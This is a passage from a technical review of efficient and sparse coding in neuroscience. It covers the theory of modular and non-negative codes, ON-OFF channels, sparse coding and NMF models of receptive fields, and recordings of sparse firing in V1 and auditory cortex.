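|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.00 | 0.94 | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| Zero 90% of the time | 0.20 | 0.27 | 2.20 | 4.20 |

An L1 penalty separates factors that are usually near zero. Non-negativity separates the factors in both rows, because the baseline depends on the lowest value a neuron would otherwise reach, however rarely it gets there. This account fits another experiment by Whittington and colleagues, who trained an autoencoder on six categories, only one of which was present at a time. The sparsity penalty did separate these categories, as did their own three constraints.

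### The range of joint values

Whittington and colleagues assumed independent factors, but factors in the world are often related. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, showed that the argument does not require independence. A mixed neuron needs a large baseline only if its factors reach their unfavourable extremes together, so the baseline depends on which combinations of values ever occur.

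For example, let e₁ and e₂ each range from −1 to 1, and suppose that extreme values of both never occur together, so that |e₁| + |e₂| is never more than 1.2. On a graph of e₁ against e₂, the data fill a square with its corners cut off. Suppose also that the shape is symmetrical, so that the factors are uncorrelated. Neurons that carry e₁ and e₂ separately still need a baseline of 1 each, and the squares of these baselines add up to 2. Neurons that carry u and v need only 1.2/√2 = 0.85 each, and the squares add up to 1.44. The variances are the same in both codes, so the mixed code uses less energy.

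The general condition covers any number of factors and any correlations between them. Let s be the factors, shifted to have mean zero and with signs chosen so that each reaches no further below zero than above it. The cheapest linear code separates them if and only if every mixture w of two or more factors satisfies

(min w·s)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

Here min is the lowest value in the data and ⟨ ⟩ is an average over the data. The left side contains the squared baseline of the mixed neuron and a correction for correlations. The right side is the sum of the squared baselines of separate neurons.

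Geometrically, the condition is that the smallest convex shape around the data must enclose an ellipse that depends on the correlations and on the lowest value of each factor. For two uncorrelated factors that both reach down to −1, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. A full square contains this circle, but the cut corners in the example pass within 0.85 of the centre, so part of the circle lies outside the shape.

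Factors spread evenly over the surface of a sphere are a borderline case. Rotating a sphere leaves it unchanged, so every rotation of the code needs the same baselines. In Zhou and Klindt's experiments, non-negative networks kept mixing these factors but separated factors that were non-negative and usually small.

Dorrell and colleagues built one dataset in which removing a single point switched the best code from separate to mixed. They also tested whether nonlinear networks follow the same pattern. In one task, a network received an image with one lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. Removing corner combinations from the training data caused hidden units to mix the two variables. Removing the diagonal, or adding a correlation while keeping all combinations possible, had much less effect.

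Dorrell and colleagues also applied the idea to apparently conflicting findings about grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. In 2019, Boccara and colleagues found that the grid pattern warps towards rewarded places, while Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotate the pattern but leave it purely spatial. Reward and position were statistically related in both experiments. However, Butler's group also let the animals forage for randomly placed rewards, so any combination of position and reward could occur, while Boccara's group kept the possible reward sites fixed for the day. In simulated networks, separate neurons encoded position and reward unless every room had fixed rewards. The theory explains the difference after the fact, and Dorrell and colleagues say it still needs experimental tests.

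One simulation suggests caution in applying the theorem to real recordings. Its data were the four corners of a square, one of which appeared only 1% of the time. A network that had to reproduce every point exactly separated the factors. With a smaller penalty for errors, the network neglected the rare corner and mixed the factors. Real animals also tolerate errors, so very rare combinations probably matter less than the theorem implies.

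In the second simulation, an animal tracked three objects with correlated positions, and each neuron encoded one object. An analyst who knew about only two of the objects would conclude that neurons encoding the third had mixed selectivity.

### From a similarity matrix to single neurons

The results so far begin with factors and derive the neurons' tuning. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, also addressed the reverse problem: whether the activity of a whole population determines the tuning of its members. They described the population by its similarity matrix Q. Each entry compares the responses to two stimuli by multiplying the two rates of each neuron and adding up the products:

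Qᵢⱼ = zᵢ · zⱼ

Rotating a code or swapping two of its neurons leaves Q unchanged. Q alone determines the average squared activity and the smallest readout weights that recover a given set of targets.

This change of variables makes many of the optimisation problems convex, meaning that a blend of two allowed solutions is also allowed, and its objective value is no higher than the same blend of theirs. In a convex problem, a solution that is best among its neighbours is best overall. The original problem is not convex. Suppose neuron 1 carries y₁ and neuron 2 carries y₂ in one solution, and the other solution has them swapped. Both solutions give the correct outputs, but if we average their activities and readout weights, both outputs become (y₁ + y₂)/2. The two solutions have the same Q, so this difficulty does not arise when Q is the variable.

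*Convex Efficient Coding* uses this to extend the condition for separating factors beyond the earlier work, which required the factors to produce orthogonal patterns in the input. If two factors produce similar patterns, small weights favour encoding them similarly. This can cause the network to mix factors it would otherwise separate, or the reverse.

The new condition again requires the data to spread far enough to enclose an ellipse, with a technical restriction on where the two may touch. The ellipse now also depends on the overlap between the input patterns and on how heavily the network penalises large weights. The condition is necessary and sufficient for the code that minimises energy to recover the original factors. The result concerns identifiability, the property that data and assumptions determine the underlying factors uniquely, up to order and scale. Previous conditions for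 related methods, including non-negative matrix factorisation, were either necessary or sufficient, but not both.

In the reverse direction, how far Q determines the tuning of single neurons depends on which rotations keep every rate non-negative. If two neurons respond to one stimulus with rates (3, 0) and to another with (0, 3), any rotation would make some rate negative, so Q determines the two tuning curves but not which neuron has which. If the responses are instead (2, 1) and (1, 2), rotating them clockwise by about 27 degrees gives (2.24, 0) and (1.79, 1.34). Q is unchanged and all the rates are still non-negative, but the first neuron's preference for the first stimulus has fallen from 2 to 1 to about 1.25 to 1.

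*Convex Efficient Coding* proves that the tuning is unique if the joint responses spread widely enough, in a similar geometric sense. Two neurons that fire at well-separated places along a track meet this condition, but two with heavily overlapping fields can fail it. Two grid cells with different spacings usually meet it, unless one spatial frequency is close to a whole-number multiple of the other. This result partly justifies the long tradition of studying neurons one at a time.

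The defence requires a single best Q. The two ON–OFF codes from the counterexample, one mixed and one unmixed, use the same amount of energy but have different similarity matrices, so we cannot use this theorem to choose between them.

### One channel or two

ON–OFF pairs are common in the retina, but many variables elsewhere in the brain seem to have a single channel. *Convex Efficient Coding* derives a rule for when splitting a variable into a pair of channels saves energy. A linear readout must exactly recover a variable I that is never negative and sometimes zero, while the code minimises the average squared activity plus λ times the sum of the squared readout weights.

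For a single channel with gain α, the rate is αI and the readout weight is 1/α, so the cost is

α² · mean(I²) + λ/α²

The energy is lowest when α⁴ = λ/mean(I²), where it equals 2√λ · √mean(I²). A channel's minimum energy is therefore proportional to the root mean square of the signal it carries.

Two channels divide the range of a signal I at a point b. The ON neuron carries the amount by which I exceeds b, and the OFF neuron carries the amount by which I falls below b. If I is uniform between 0 and 1, a single channel carrying the whole signal has a root mean square of 0.577. Splitting at b = 0.5 gives each channel a root mean square of 0.204, and their sum, 0.408, is 29% lower than the single-channel value.

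To find where the advantage ends, start with a single channel and raise b slightly above zero. The OFF neuron now fires mainly when I = 0, and its signal has a root mean square of about b√Prob(I = 0). The ON neuron's signal shrinks by about b · mean(I)/√mean(I²). The split is not worth making if the added cost is larger than the saving, which happens when

Prob(I = 0) > (mean I)² / mean(I²)

Because the problem is convex in Q, a single-channel code that no small change can improve is the best code overall.

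Suppose I is zero with probability q and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Then mean I = (1 − q)/2 and mean(I²) = (1 − q)/3, so the right side of the rule is 3(1 − q)/4. One channel is enough when q > 3(1 − q)/4, which simplifies to q > 3/7, or about 43%. For example, two channels use less energy at q = 0.2, where the right side is 0.6, while one channel uses less at q = 0.6, where it is 0.3.

The right side of the rule is the fraction in Vinje and Gallant's sparseness measure. This fraction cannot exceed the probability that I is positive, so any variable that is zero more than half the time needs only one channel.

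The rule matches a conjecture that Sterling and Laughlin made in 2015, and *Convex Efficient Coding* proposes that it explains why dense retinal codes split a variable between two channels and sparse cortical codes do not. In simulations, the model switched from two channels to one at the predicted point. The simulations used an artificial variable, so the explanation still depends on how often the variables that real neurons encode are at their lowest value.

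### Assumptions behind the proofs

All of these proofs assume that later neurons read the code by taking weighted sums, and most assume that those neurons need only the factors themselves. But a brain often needs combinations of factors, such as a particular smell in a particular place. If some neurons respond to combinations, a weighted sum can pick those combinations out. Whittington and colleagues give the example of the fruit fly's mushroom body, where cells combine their inputs almost at random and expand the number of dimensions about tenfold. When a brain needs combinations, saving energy would therefore compete with making the code easy to use.

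The problems in *Convex Efficient Coding* are convex only if there are at least as many neurons as stimuli, although its condition for recovering factors requires only one more neuron than there are factors. The theory also doesn't provide a practical way to find the best code, because checking whether non-negative rates could have produced a given Q is computationally intractable in general.

For neuroscience, the most doubtful assumption is probably that energy grows with the square of the firing rate. In the energy budgets, each spike uses a fixed amount of energy, so energy is proportional to the rate. A neuron with the rate 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ + 1.4 fires at 1.4 on average. If two neurons carry the two parts separately, their average rates are 0.8 and 0.6, which add up to the same 1.4. Splitting the neuron therefore reduces the sum of the squared rates but not the average number of spikes.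 Dorrell and colleagues extended their result for factors that can occur in all combinations to energy that grows as any power of the rate above 1. For energy proportional to the rate, they could guarantee only that separating the factors uses no more energy than mixing them.

The ON–OFF rule also changes. If the energy term for activity is proportional to the rate and the readout term stays squared, the threshold formula no longer applies. Splitting a variable that is uniform between 0 and 1 at its midpoint still saves energy, but about 21% instead of 29%.

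## Models trained on natural images, sounds and motion

The theorems in the previous section start from a known set of factors. For photographs, these factors are not given, so a model of vision has to learn from the images which patterns to represent. Researchers have trained sparse and non-negative models on natural images, sounds and motion, and compared the learned patterns with the receptive fields of real neurons.

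### One objective, two alternating steps

Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), described each small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of patterns from a dictionary:

x ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

Here x is the list of pixel values, each φ is a pattern of the same size as the patch, and the weights a are the code. Apart from constants, training minimises

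E = ½ ‖x − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. Olshausen and Field tried three forms of S, including the absolute value |a|, which gives the L1 penalty, and all three led to similar dictionaries.

Training alternates between two steps. The first infers the code for a patch while the dictionary stays fixed. Each activity changes at the rate

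bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − λS′(aᵢ)

until it settles. Here bᵢ measures how well pattern i matches the patch, and Cᵢⱼ measures how much patterns i and j overlap.

A patch of two pixels with values (2, 0) can be coded with two overlapping patterns, φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0.8, 0.6). The matches are b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 1.6, so two independent filters would both respond strongly. With an L1 penalty and λ = 0.2, the activities settle at a₁ = 1.8 and a₂ = 0. The first unit already accounts for 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44 of the second pattern's match, and the remaining 0.16 is less than the penalty of 0.2 per unit of activity.

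A unit's response therefore depends on the other patterns in the dictionary as well as on how well its own pattern matches the input. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) proposed that this competition between units explains some mild nonlinearities in real V1 cells.

The second step holds the codes fixed and improves the dictionary. Each pattern moves a little towards whatever the reconstruction missed while that pattern was active:

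change in φᵢ = η · average of aᵢ(x − Σⱼ aⱼφⱼ)

where η is a small learning rate. In the example, the reconstruction misses (0.2, 0) and only φ₁ is active, so φ₁ grows slightly longer and φ₂ stays as it is. If patches that activate φ₁ usually had some light in the second pixel too, φ₁ would gradually tilt towards it.

Doubling every pattern and halving every activity leaves the reconstruction unchanged and halves the L1 penalty, so minimizing the objective would make the patterns grow without limit. Olshausen and Field prevented this by adjusting the length of each pattern until all the activities had the same variance. Many later models fix each pattern's length at 1 instead.

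Dodds (2018), in *Statistical learning models of sensory processing and implications of biological constraints*, derives the same two steps from probability theory. The L1 penalty amounts to assuming that each activity is usually near zero and occasionally large, and the inferred code is the most probable one for the patch under that assumption. The model learns from that code alone and ignores less probable ones. Dodds knew of no study showing that ignoring the others is justified for natural images, although a model that sampled many codes reached similar results.

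### What emerged from natural images

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of nature in the American northwest. They first whitened the photographs, which evens out coarse and fine detail, because coarse detail would otherwise dominate the squared error. The patterns began as random noise and stabilised after about 400,000 patches.

Most of the learned patterns looked like short pieces of edge or stripe. Each covered a small part of the patch, had a preferred orientation and contained a limited range of spatial frequencies. Simple cells, the V1 neurons whose response is roughly a weighted sum of the light in their receptive fields, have the same three properties.

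The learned patterns were close to the receptive fields of simple cells, but they spanned a narrower range of spatial frequencies (1.1 octaves on average, compared with about 1.5) and were less elongated (1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2).

Learning also made the code sparser. At a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance, the kurtosis of the activities rose from 7.0 with random patterns to 20 with learned ones. The penalty already made activity fairly sparse with random patterns, so only the further rise to 20 is evidence about the images themselves.

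Earlier attempts had used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most and makes the activities uncorrelated. On natural images it gives patterns that spread across the whole patch, unlike V1 receptive fields. It gives the same patterns for noise that has no edges but has the same average mix of coarse and fine detail as natural images. Edges depend on relations among many pixels, which correlations between pairs of pixels cannot capture.

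Olshausen and Field also tested their algorithm on artificial images built from known sparse components. It recovered the components even when they overlapped, but such tests don't establish the conditions under which a dictionary is unique.

### Separate channels for light and dark

Both the inputs and the activities in this model can be negative, unlike the ON and OFF signals that reach V1 and real firing rates. Patrik Hoyer argued for a non-negative version in *Modeling Receptive Fields with Non-Negative Sparse Coding* (2003), partly for this reason and partly because of the intuition that parts add up to wholes.

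Hoyer took whitened patches of 12 × 12 pixels and gave each pixel two numbers, one for the ON channel and one for the OFF channel. Each patch became 288 non-negative numbers, of which at most 144 were above zero.

This change prevents patterns from cancelling each other. Suppose one pattern adds 2 units of light to a pixel and another adds 2 units of dark. With signed numbers, the sum is 0, which exactly describes a neutral pixel. With two channels, the sum is (2, 2), but a neutral pixel is (0, 0), so the model is penalized for an error in both channels.

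Hoyer, in *Non-negative sparse coding* (2002), had set out the general method. It uses the objective above with an L1 penalty and requires the data, the patterns and the activities all to be non-negative. For a fixed dictionary, a simple rule finds the best code:

new aᵢ = aᵢ · bᵢ / (Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ + λ)

Every factor in the rule is non-negative, so no activity can change sign. In the two-pixel example, a₁ stops changing at 1.8, where the multiplier is 2 / (1.8 + 0.2) = 1. The multiplier for a₂ is then 1.6 / (1.44 + 0.2), or about 0.98, so a₂ shrinks toward zero by about 2% per round. Hoyer proved that the rule never increases the objective. Learning the dictionary as well is not guaranteed to reach the best overall solution.

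Setting λ to zero leaves non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table of non-negative data as the product of two smaller non-negative tables, one of patterns and one of activities. In *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, Hoyer (2004) trained plain NMF on the ON and OFF channels of natural images, and it learned round blobs. When he required each unit to be active for few patches, it learned oriented edges and lines. He set each unit's sparseness to 0.85 on a scale that uses the same ratio as the earlier measure S. The equivalent value of S would be about 0.98.

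Non-negativity alone therefore doesn't produce V1-like patterns from this input. The orientation came from requiring sparseness, as in the original signed model.

### Parts of faces

In the best-known application of plain NMF, Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung used it in 1999 to learn 49 patterns from pictures of faces, each 19 × 19 = 361 pixels. Many of the patterns resembled parts of a face, such as eyes, noses and mouths, whereas principal component analysis gave patterns that covered the whole face.

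A face with two pixels, the first for the eyes and the second for the mouth, shows why. If the data contain (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a signed model can use the whole-face patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1), because half of each adds up to (1, 0). A non-negative model cannot use (1, 1) to describe (1, 0), because that would add a mouth that no other pattern could remove. Apart from scale, its only two patterns that fit all the data exactly are the parts, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

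The argument depends on the zeros in the data. If the faces were instead (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1.5, 1.5), the patterns (1, 2) and (2, 1) would also fit exactly, and each covers the whole face. Hoyer repeated Lee and Seung's experiment and found parts, but NMF gave whole faces on another set of photographs, in which the faces were less well aligned. He recovered parts from the second set by requiring each pattern to cover only a small area.

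On Lee and Seung's set, he also tried making the activities sparse instead of the patterns, and the resulting patterns were whole faces. If only a few units may be active for each picture, each has to account for more of it. For these faces, sparse activity worked against a parts-based code, although Beyeler and colleagues present sparse and parts-based codes as two results of the same scheme.

### How neurons could compute such a code

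Finding a sparse code is an optimisation problem, and neurons would have to solve it quickly by exchanging signals. Christopher Rozell and colleagues showed how in their locally competitive algorithm. Each unit has an internal voltage uᵢ, which changes at a rate proportional to

bᵢ − uᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼaⱼ

and, in the non-negative version, the unit's output is aᵢ = max(uᵢ − λ, 0). The patch drives the units whose patterns match it. Active units inhibit others in proportion to how much their patterns overlap, and a unit sends no output until its voltage passes the threshold λ.

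In the two-pixel example, both voltages rise at first and both units begin to respond. The first unit's voltage rises faster, and its inhibition then lowers the second unit's voltage to 1.6 − 1.44 = 0.16, below the threshold of 0.2. The outputs settle at 1.8 and 0, the code that minimises the objective. The circuit's threshold thus has the same effect as the L1 penalty in the equation.

Learning is harder to carry out in a real circuit. Olshausen and Field's update adjusts each connection using the part of the input that the whole population failed to reconstruct, which depends on the activities and patterns of all the other units. Synapses probably have access only to the activity of the two cells they connect.

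Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, built a network, SAILnet, that uses only such local information. Its units accumulate input, fire an all-or-nothing spike at a threshold and inhibit one another. If nᵢ is the number of spikes that unit i fires for a patch and p is a low target for the average, the three learning rules are

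- connection from pixel k to unit i: change in Qᵢₖ ∝ nᵢ(xₖ − nᵢQᵢₖ)
- inhibition between units i and j: change in Wᵢⱼ ∝ nᵢnⱼ − p²
- threshold of unit i: change in θᵢ ∝ nᵢ − p

The first rule strengthens a unit's connections from pixels that are bright when it fires, and keeps those connections from growing without limit. The second increases inhibition between units that fire together more often than expected by chance. The third raises the threshold of a unit that fires too much and lowers it for one that fires too little.

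Zylberberg and colleagues proved that the local learning rule approximates the non-local one when activity is sparse and uncorrelated. The two rules differ by terms that contain nᵢnⱼ, the product of two different units' spike counts. In the trained network, 1,536 units fired a total of about 75 spikes per patch, or about 0.05 each. If the units are uncorrelated, nᵢnⱼ averages about 0.0025, and the terms also tend to cancel because their signs are mixed. Sparse activity might therefore help neurons learn a shared code, a benefit separate from saving energy.

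Dodds found that a model with local learning rules needs whitened input to learn sparse features. This may be one reason the retina removes correlations between neighbouring points before signals reach V1.

In *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding*, Lian, Grayden and colleagues (2019) point out two ways SAILnet still departs from biology. Its connections can switch between excitation and inhibition during learning, unlike those of real neurons, and it has no separate ON and OFF inputs. Lian and colleagues' model, based on the locally competitive algorithm, has separate ON and OFF channels and connections of fixed sign.

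After training on natural images, the model of Lian and colleagues reproduced several details of simple cells. For example, where a bright spot excites a cell, a dark spot in the same place inhibits it. However, the model includes direct inhibitory connections between the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye, and the cortex. In the brain, that inhibition would have to pass through intermediate cells.

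Alreja, Nemenman and Rozell, in *Constrained brain volume in an efficient coding model* (2022), modeled the inhibitory cells as a separate population. They held the total at 1,200 neurons and varied the ratio of excitatory to inhibitory cells. Too few excitatory cells made the dictionary too small, and too few inhibitory cells prevented the circuit from computing the code accurately.

At one setting of λ, the reconstruction was best at about 6.5 excitatory cells for each inhibitory one, and sparseness and energy use were best at nearly the same ratio. Measured ratios in mammalian cortex range from about 3 to 9. This match is encouraging but weak evidence, because the best ratio rises with λ, which the modellers chose. They also predicted that species with sparser activity should have relatively fewer inhibitory cells, which is a better test of the model. Their first comparison of recordings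 from mice, cats and monkeys was consistent with this prediction.

### The variety of real receptive fields

Olshausen and Field's model learned patterns that were more uniform than real receptive fields. Some simple cells in monkeys have small round fields with no preferred orientation, and the original model produced none of these.

Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer used a penalty that counts active units, whereas the L1 penalty adds up their activity. One unit at 2 and two units at 1 have the same L1 penalty, but Rehn and Sommer's penalty is twice as large for the two-unit code and does not increase with the strength of a response. With such a penalty, the first unit in the two-pixel example would stay at its full value of 2 instead of shrinking to 1.8.

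Zylberberg and colleagues reported that the model with this "hard" sparseness learned small round fields, striped fields and long edge detectors, in quantitative agreement with recordings from V1. They described it as the only earlier sparse coding model to do this from natural images alone.

SAILnet produced the same variety. Its units fire whole spikes, and only rarely, so few can be active at once, which has much the same effect as counting active units. Zylberberg and colleagues compared the lengths and widths of its fields with those of macaque simple cells, and the model's fields covered the whole range of the recorded ones. The comparison used only the 116 of 250 macaque fields to which they could fit a standard striped shape. Covering the range also doesn't show that the model produces each kind of field as often as the monkey does.

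These results favour a limit on the number of active units, but not decisively. Olshausen and colleagues later obtained round fields with a penalty on total activity by using many more units than pixels. The number of units and the form of the penalty can therefore have similar effects on field shapes, so the shapes are evidence about one only if the other is correct in the model.

### Sounds and self-motion

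Sparse coding models of hearing usually take a spectrogram as input, which shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. Beyeler and colleagues report that such models have described the receptive fields of primary auditory cortex well. Dodds found that natural sounds and natural images both suit sparse coding but differ in their sparse structure, so the success of sparse coding in V1 may not carry over directly to hearing.

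He also found that a well-known efficient coding model of the auditory nerve used the whole sound to compute its code for each moment, whereas an ear has to respond before later sound arrives. Requiring the model to work without future sound removed a mismatch with the recordings.

Beyeler and colleagues applied NMF to motion. When an animal moves, the image flows across its retina, expanding from one point as the animal walks forward and sliding sideways as its eyes turn. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) of the monkey cortex respond to the direction and speed of motion in particular parts of the visual field. They send signals to area MSTd, where neurons respond to large patterns of flow.

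The researchers simulated the responses of 9,000 MT neurons and used NMF to describe them with 64 units. Like MSTd neurons, these units preferred mixtures of forward or sideways movement and rotation within part of the visual field. They also reproduced properties of the MSTd population, such as an excess of cells that prefer sideways movement. The units predicted the direction of travel best at the same level of sparseness at which they most resembled real neurons, which makes the match more convincing.

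Most of the units carried information about both the direction of travel and the rotation of the eyes. This does not contradict the theorems in which non-negative neurons each represent one factor, because those theorems assume that the input is a weighted sum of the factors. The responses of MT neurons are not such a sum, since each neuron is tuned to a particular speed and direction. NMF also had to reconstruct the MT responses, not the factors behind them.

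The review by Beyeler and colleagues extends the case to other brain areas. In a model of the retrosplenial cortex, which helps rats navigate, 30 units learned from 417 inputs describing position and movement fell into the same groups as recorded neurons. For smell, NMF reduced people's ratings of 144 odours on 146 descriptions, such as "sweet" and "heavy", to ten patterns. This result concerns how people describe smells, so it is at most indirect evidence about neurons. The review also lists areas where the scheme seems not to apply, including the prefrontal and motor cortex.

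### Dictionaries that expand and dictionaries that compress

These models are all called sparse or non-negative coding, but some have many more units than inputs and others have far fewer.

| Model | Inputs | Units | Units per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAILnet | 256 | 1,536 | 6 |
| Olshausen and Field, 1996 | 256 | 192 | 0.75 |
| Lee and Seung's faces | 361 | 49 | 0.14 |
| Retrosplenial cortex | 417 | 30 | 0.07 |
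| Area MSTd | 9,000 | 64 | 0.007 |

Plain NMF needs fewer units than inputs. With as many units as inputs, each unit could copy one input, and the error would be zero even though the model had learned nothing. Sparse coding can use more units than inputs because copying the inputs would lead to a large sparsity penalty.

Hoyer compared non-negative sparse coding with plain non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) on images of 3 × 3 pixels built from ten patterns, six single bars and four double bars. Non-negative sparse coding with ten units found all ten patterns. NMF with six units found the six single bars. These are enough to describe every image exactly, because a double bar is two single bars side by side. With ten units, NMF did not find all the single bars.

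The larger dictionary's double-bar units lower the penalty for coding a double bar. If all patterns have length 1, coding a double bar with pixel values of 1 takes either two single-bar units at √3 each, a total of 3.46, or one double-bar unit at √6 ≈ 2.45.

Beyeler and colleagues define non-negative sparse coding as a way to reduce the number of dimensions, but Hoyer demonstrated the method with more patterns than pixels. The brain has both expanding and converging pathways. V1 has far more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres, while pathways from the cortex to the basal ganglia, deep structures that help select actions, converge by a factor of 10 to 10,000.

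Success for one kind of model is therefore not evidence for the other. The 64 units are also part of the model and do not describe the anatomy of MSTd. Beyeler and colleagues warn that simulated circuits usually have far fewer units than real ones and may underestimate the complexity of the task.

### From resemblance to mechanism

Sparse coding is not the only objective that leads to V1-like receptive fields, which limits how much the resemblance can prove.

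In 1997, Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski obtained edge-like filters with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for outputs that are as statistically independent as possible. ICA is closely related to sparse coding. Hoyer notes that, with a different constraint on scale, his objective matches that of a noisy version of ICA. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) brought the two methods even closer by extending ICA to handle noise and overcomplete dictionaries.

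Other models have less in common with sparse coding. Jarmo Hurri and Aapo Hyvärinen trained filters on natural video so that the strength of their responses changed slowly over time, and the filters came to resemble simple cells. Dai and Exarchakis, in *What Are the Invariant Occlusive Components of Image Patches*, used a model in which nearer objects hide farther ones instead of adding to them, and found both striped and round receptive fields.

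*Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* (Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst, 2012) starts from a learning rule for single neurons, with no explicit goal of reconstructing the image. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* reports that networks trained to name the objects in photographs also predict the responses of V1 neurons well, but, as its title indicates, they do not model optic flow tuning well in MSTd.

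The main thing these models share is their training data. Olshausen and Field remarked that their result should not be surprising, because natural images contain localised, oriented structure. The learned dictionaries are thus good evidence that a few patterns at a time can describe natural images well, but much weaker evidence that V1 neurons developed their receptive fields to keep activity sparse.

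The receptive fields are even weaker evidence about the circuit, because Olshausen and Field's equations, SAILnet and the model of Lian and colleagues produce similar fields although they compute and learn in different ways.

It is also unclear what a firing rate represents in such a model. Olshausen and Field treat it as the single best estimate of how strongly a pattern is present. Hoyer and Hyvärinen, in *Interpreting Neural Response Variability as Monte Carlo Sampling of the Posterior* (2002), proposed that it is a random sample from the plausible values of that strength, which would explain why a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies. In their simulation, response variance grew with the mean, as it does in real neurons, but at a different rate.

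Predictions about properties other than receptive field shape can better distinguish the candidate models. In *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, Zhu and Rozell (2013) implemented sparse coding as a dynamical system and reproduced many of the ways a stimulus outside a V1 cell's receptive field changes the cell's response. Competition between units produces these effects, because when one unit represents part of the image, less is left for its neighbours to represent. A bank of independent linear filters lacks this competition, even if every filter matches the shape of a V1 receptive field.

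In *Inference via sparse coding in a hierarchical vision model*, Bowren, Sanchez-Giraldo and Schwartz (2022) built a model of V2, the visual area that follows V1, and trained its last stage with either ICA or non-negative sparse coding. ICA was better at all three classification tasks, which involved textures, angles and telling figures from their background. Sparse coding was better at filling in deleted parts of an image, and with a strong enough sparsity penalty it came closer to V2's measured sensitivity to texture. Raising the penalty makes each unit represent a larger structure, such as a curve or a corner, so the model can infer a missing piece from the parts that remain, but it also makes the model reproduce the image less exactly.

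## Recordings of how sparsely neurons fire

Sparse coding models predict both V1-like receptive fields and sparse activity, but recordings from animals vary in how sparse the activity is. In some studies fewer than 1% of neurons respond strongly at a time, while in others most neurons keep firing and signal by raising or lowering their firing rates.

### Showing a neuron more of the scene

Stimuli just outside a V1 neuron's receptive field don't make it fire by themselves, but they can strengthen or weaken its response to stimuli inside the field. Vinje and Gallant measured how these surrounding stimuli affect sparseness. They recorded 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques while showing the monkeys movies that imitated what each neuron would receive as the monkey's gaze moved across a photograph. The movies filled a circle between one and four times as wide as the neuron's receptive field.

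| Width of the movie, in receptive fields | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lifetime sparseness S | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| The same, with rates averaged over each fixation | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Kurtosis of all responses pooled | 4.1 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 10.2 |

V1 neurons often fire a burst when the gaze lands on a new spot and then fire less. Averaging over each fixation removes these bursts, which lowers S, but the trend remains.

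The surround mostly suppressed firing. In 36 neurons that Vinje and Gallant analysed in more detail, it significantly changed the response in 29% of movie frames, and reductions outnumbered increases by about 4.5 to 1. The surround also made different neurons' responses less alike. Vinje and Gallant treated each neuron's responses to a movie as a vector and measured the angle between pairs of these vectors, where 90 degrees would mean that the two neurons never fired during the same frame. The average angle rose from 51 degrees with the smallest movies to 67 degrees with the largest.

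Vinje and Gallant concluded that V1 uses a sparse code matched to the structure of natural scenes. The evidence for sparseness is good, though a sparseness index (S) of 0.62 is moderate, since an exponential distribution of rates gives about 0.5. The evidence for a match to natural scenes is weaker, because in their recordings from 22 neurons, responses to rapid sequences of gratings (striped patterns) were about as sparse as responses to natural movies of the same size.

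It is also unclear how the surround suppresses firing. *Surround suppression and sparse coding in visual and barrel cortices* (Sachdev, Krause and Mazer, 2012) compares two studies that recorded voltages inside V1 cells. One used natural stimuli and found that larger stimuli increased inhibition. The other used gratings and found that excitation and inhibition both decreased. The first result fits the competition between units in sparse coding models. In the second, V1 neurons may simply have received less input.

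### Quiet cells in the auditory cortex

Most physiologists record with metal electrodes that detect spikes from outside the cell. They find a neuron by noticing its spikes, so they tend to miss neurons that rarely fire. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, instead found each cell by pressing the tip of a glass pipette against it, which raises the electrical resistance at the tip whether or not the cell is firing.

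Researchers recorded 145 neurons in awake rats while playing tones, sweeps, noise bursts and natural sounds. In any 50-millisecond window, fewer than 5% of the neurons fired more than 20 spikes per second above their baseline. This is a low threshold, equal to one extra spike per window. Half of the neurons showed no significant change in firing in any window in response to any tone or sweep, although they might have responded to other sounds.

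Activity was sparse because half of the neurons did not respond and the others usually responded briefly and weakly. Narrow tuning was not the cause, since neurons that responded to tones often did so over a wide range of frequencies.

Without sound, the median rate was 2.8 spikes per second and the mean was 4.9. The mean was higher because 23 of the neurons, or 16%, fired half of all the spikes. The mean of 4.9 is within the range of 3 to 5.5 spikes per second that the energy budget for rodent cortex allows. During sounds, the mean rose to between 5.4 and 7.0, depending on the time window. Many of the most active cells had the narrow, symmetrical spikes typical of inhibitory neurons, so the excitatory neurons' rates were probably lower than these averages.

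### Imaging hundreds of neurons at once

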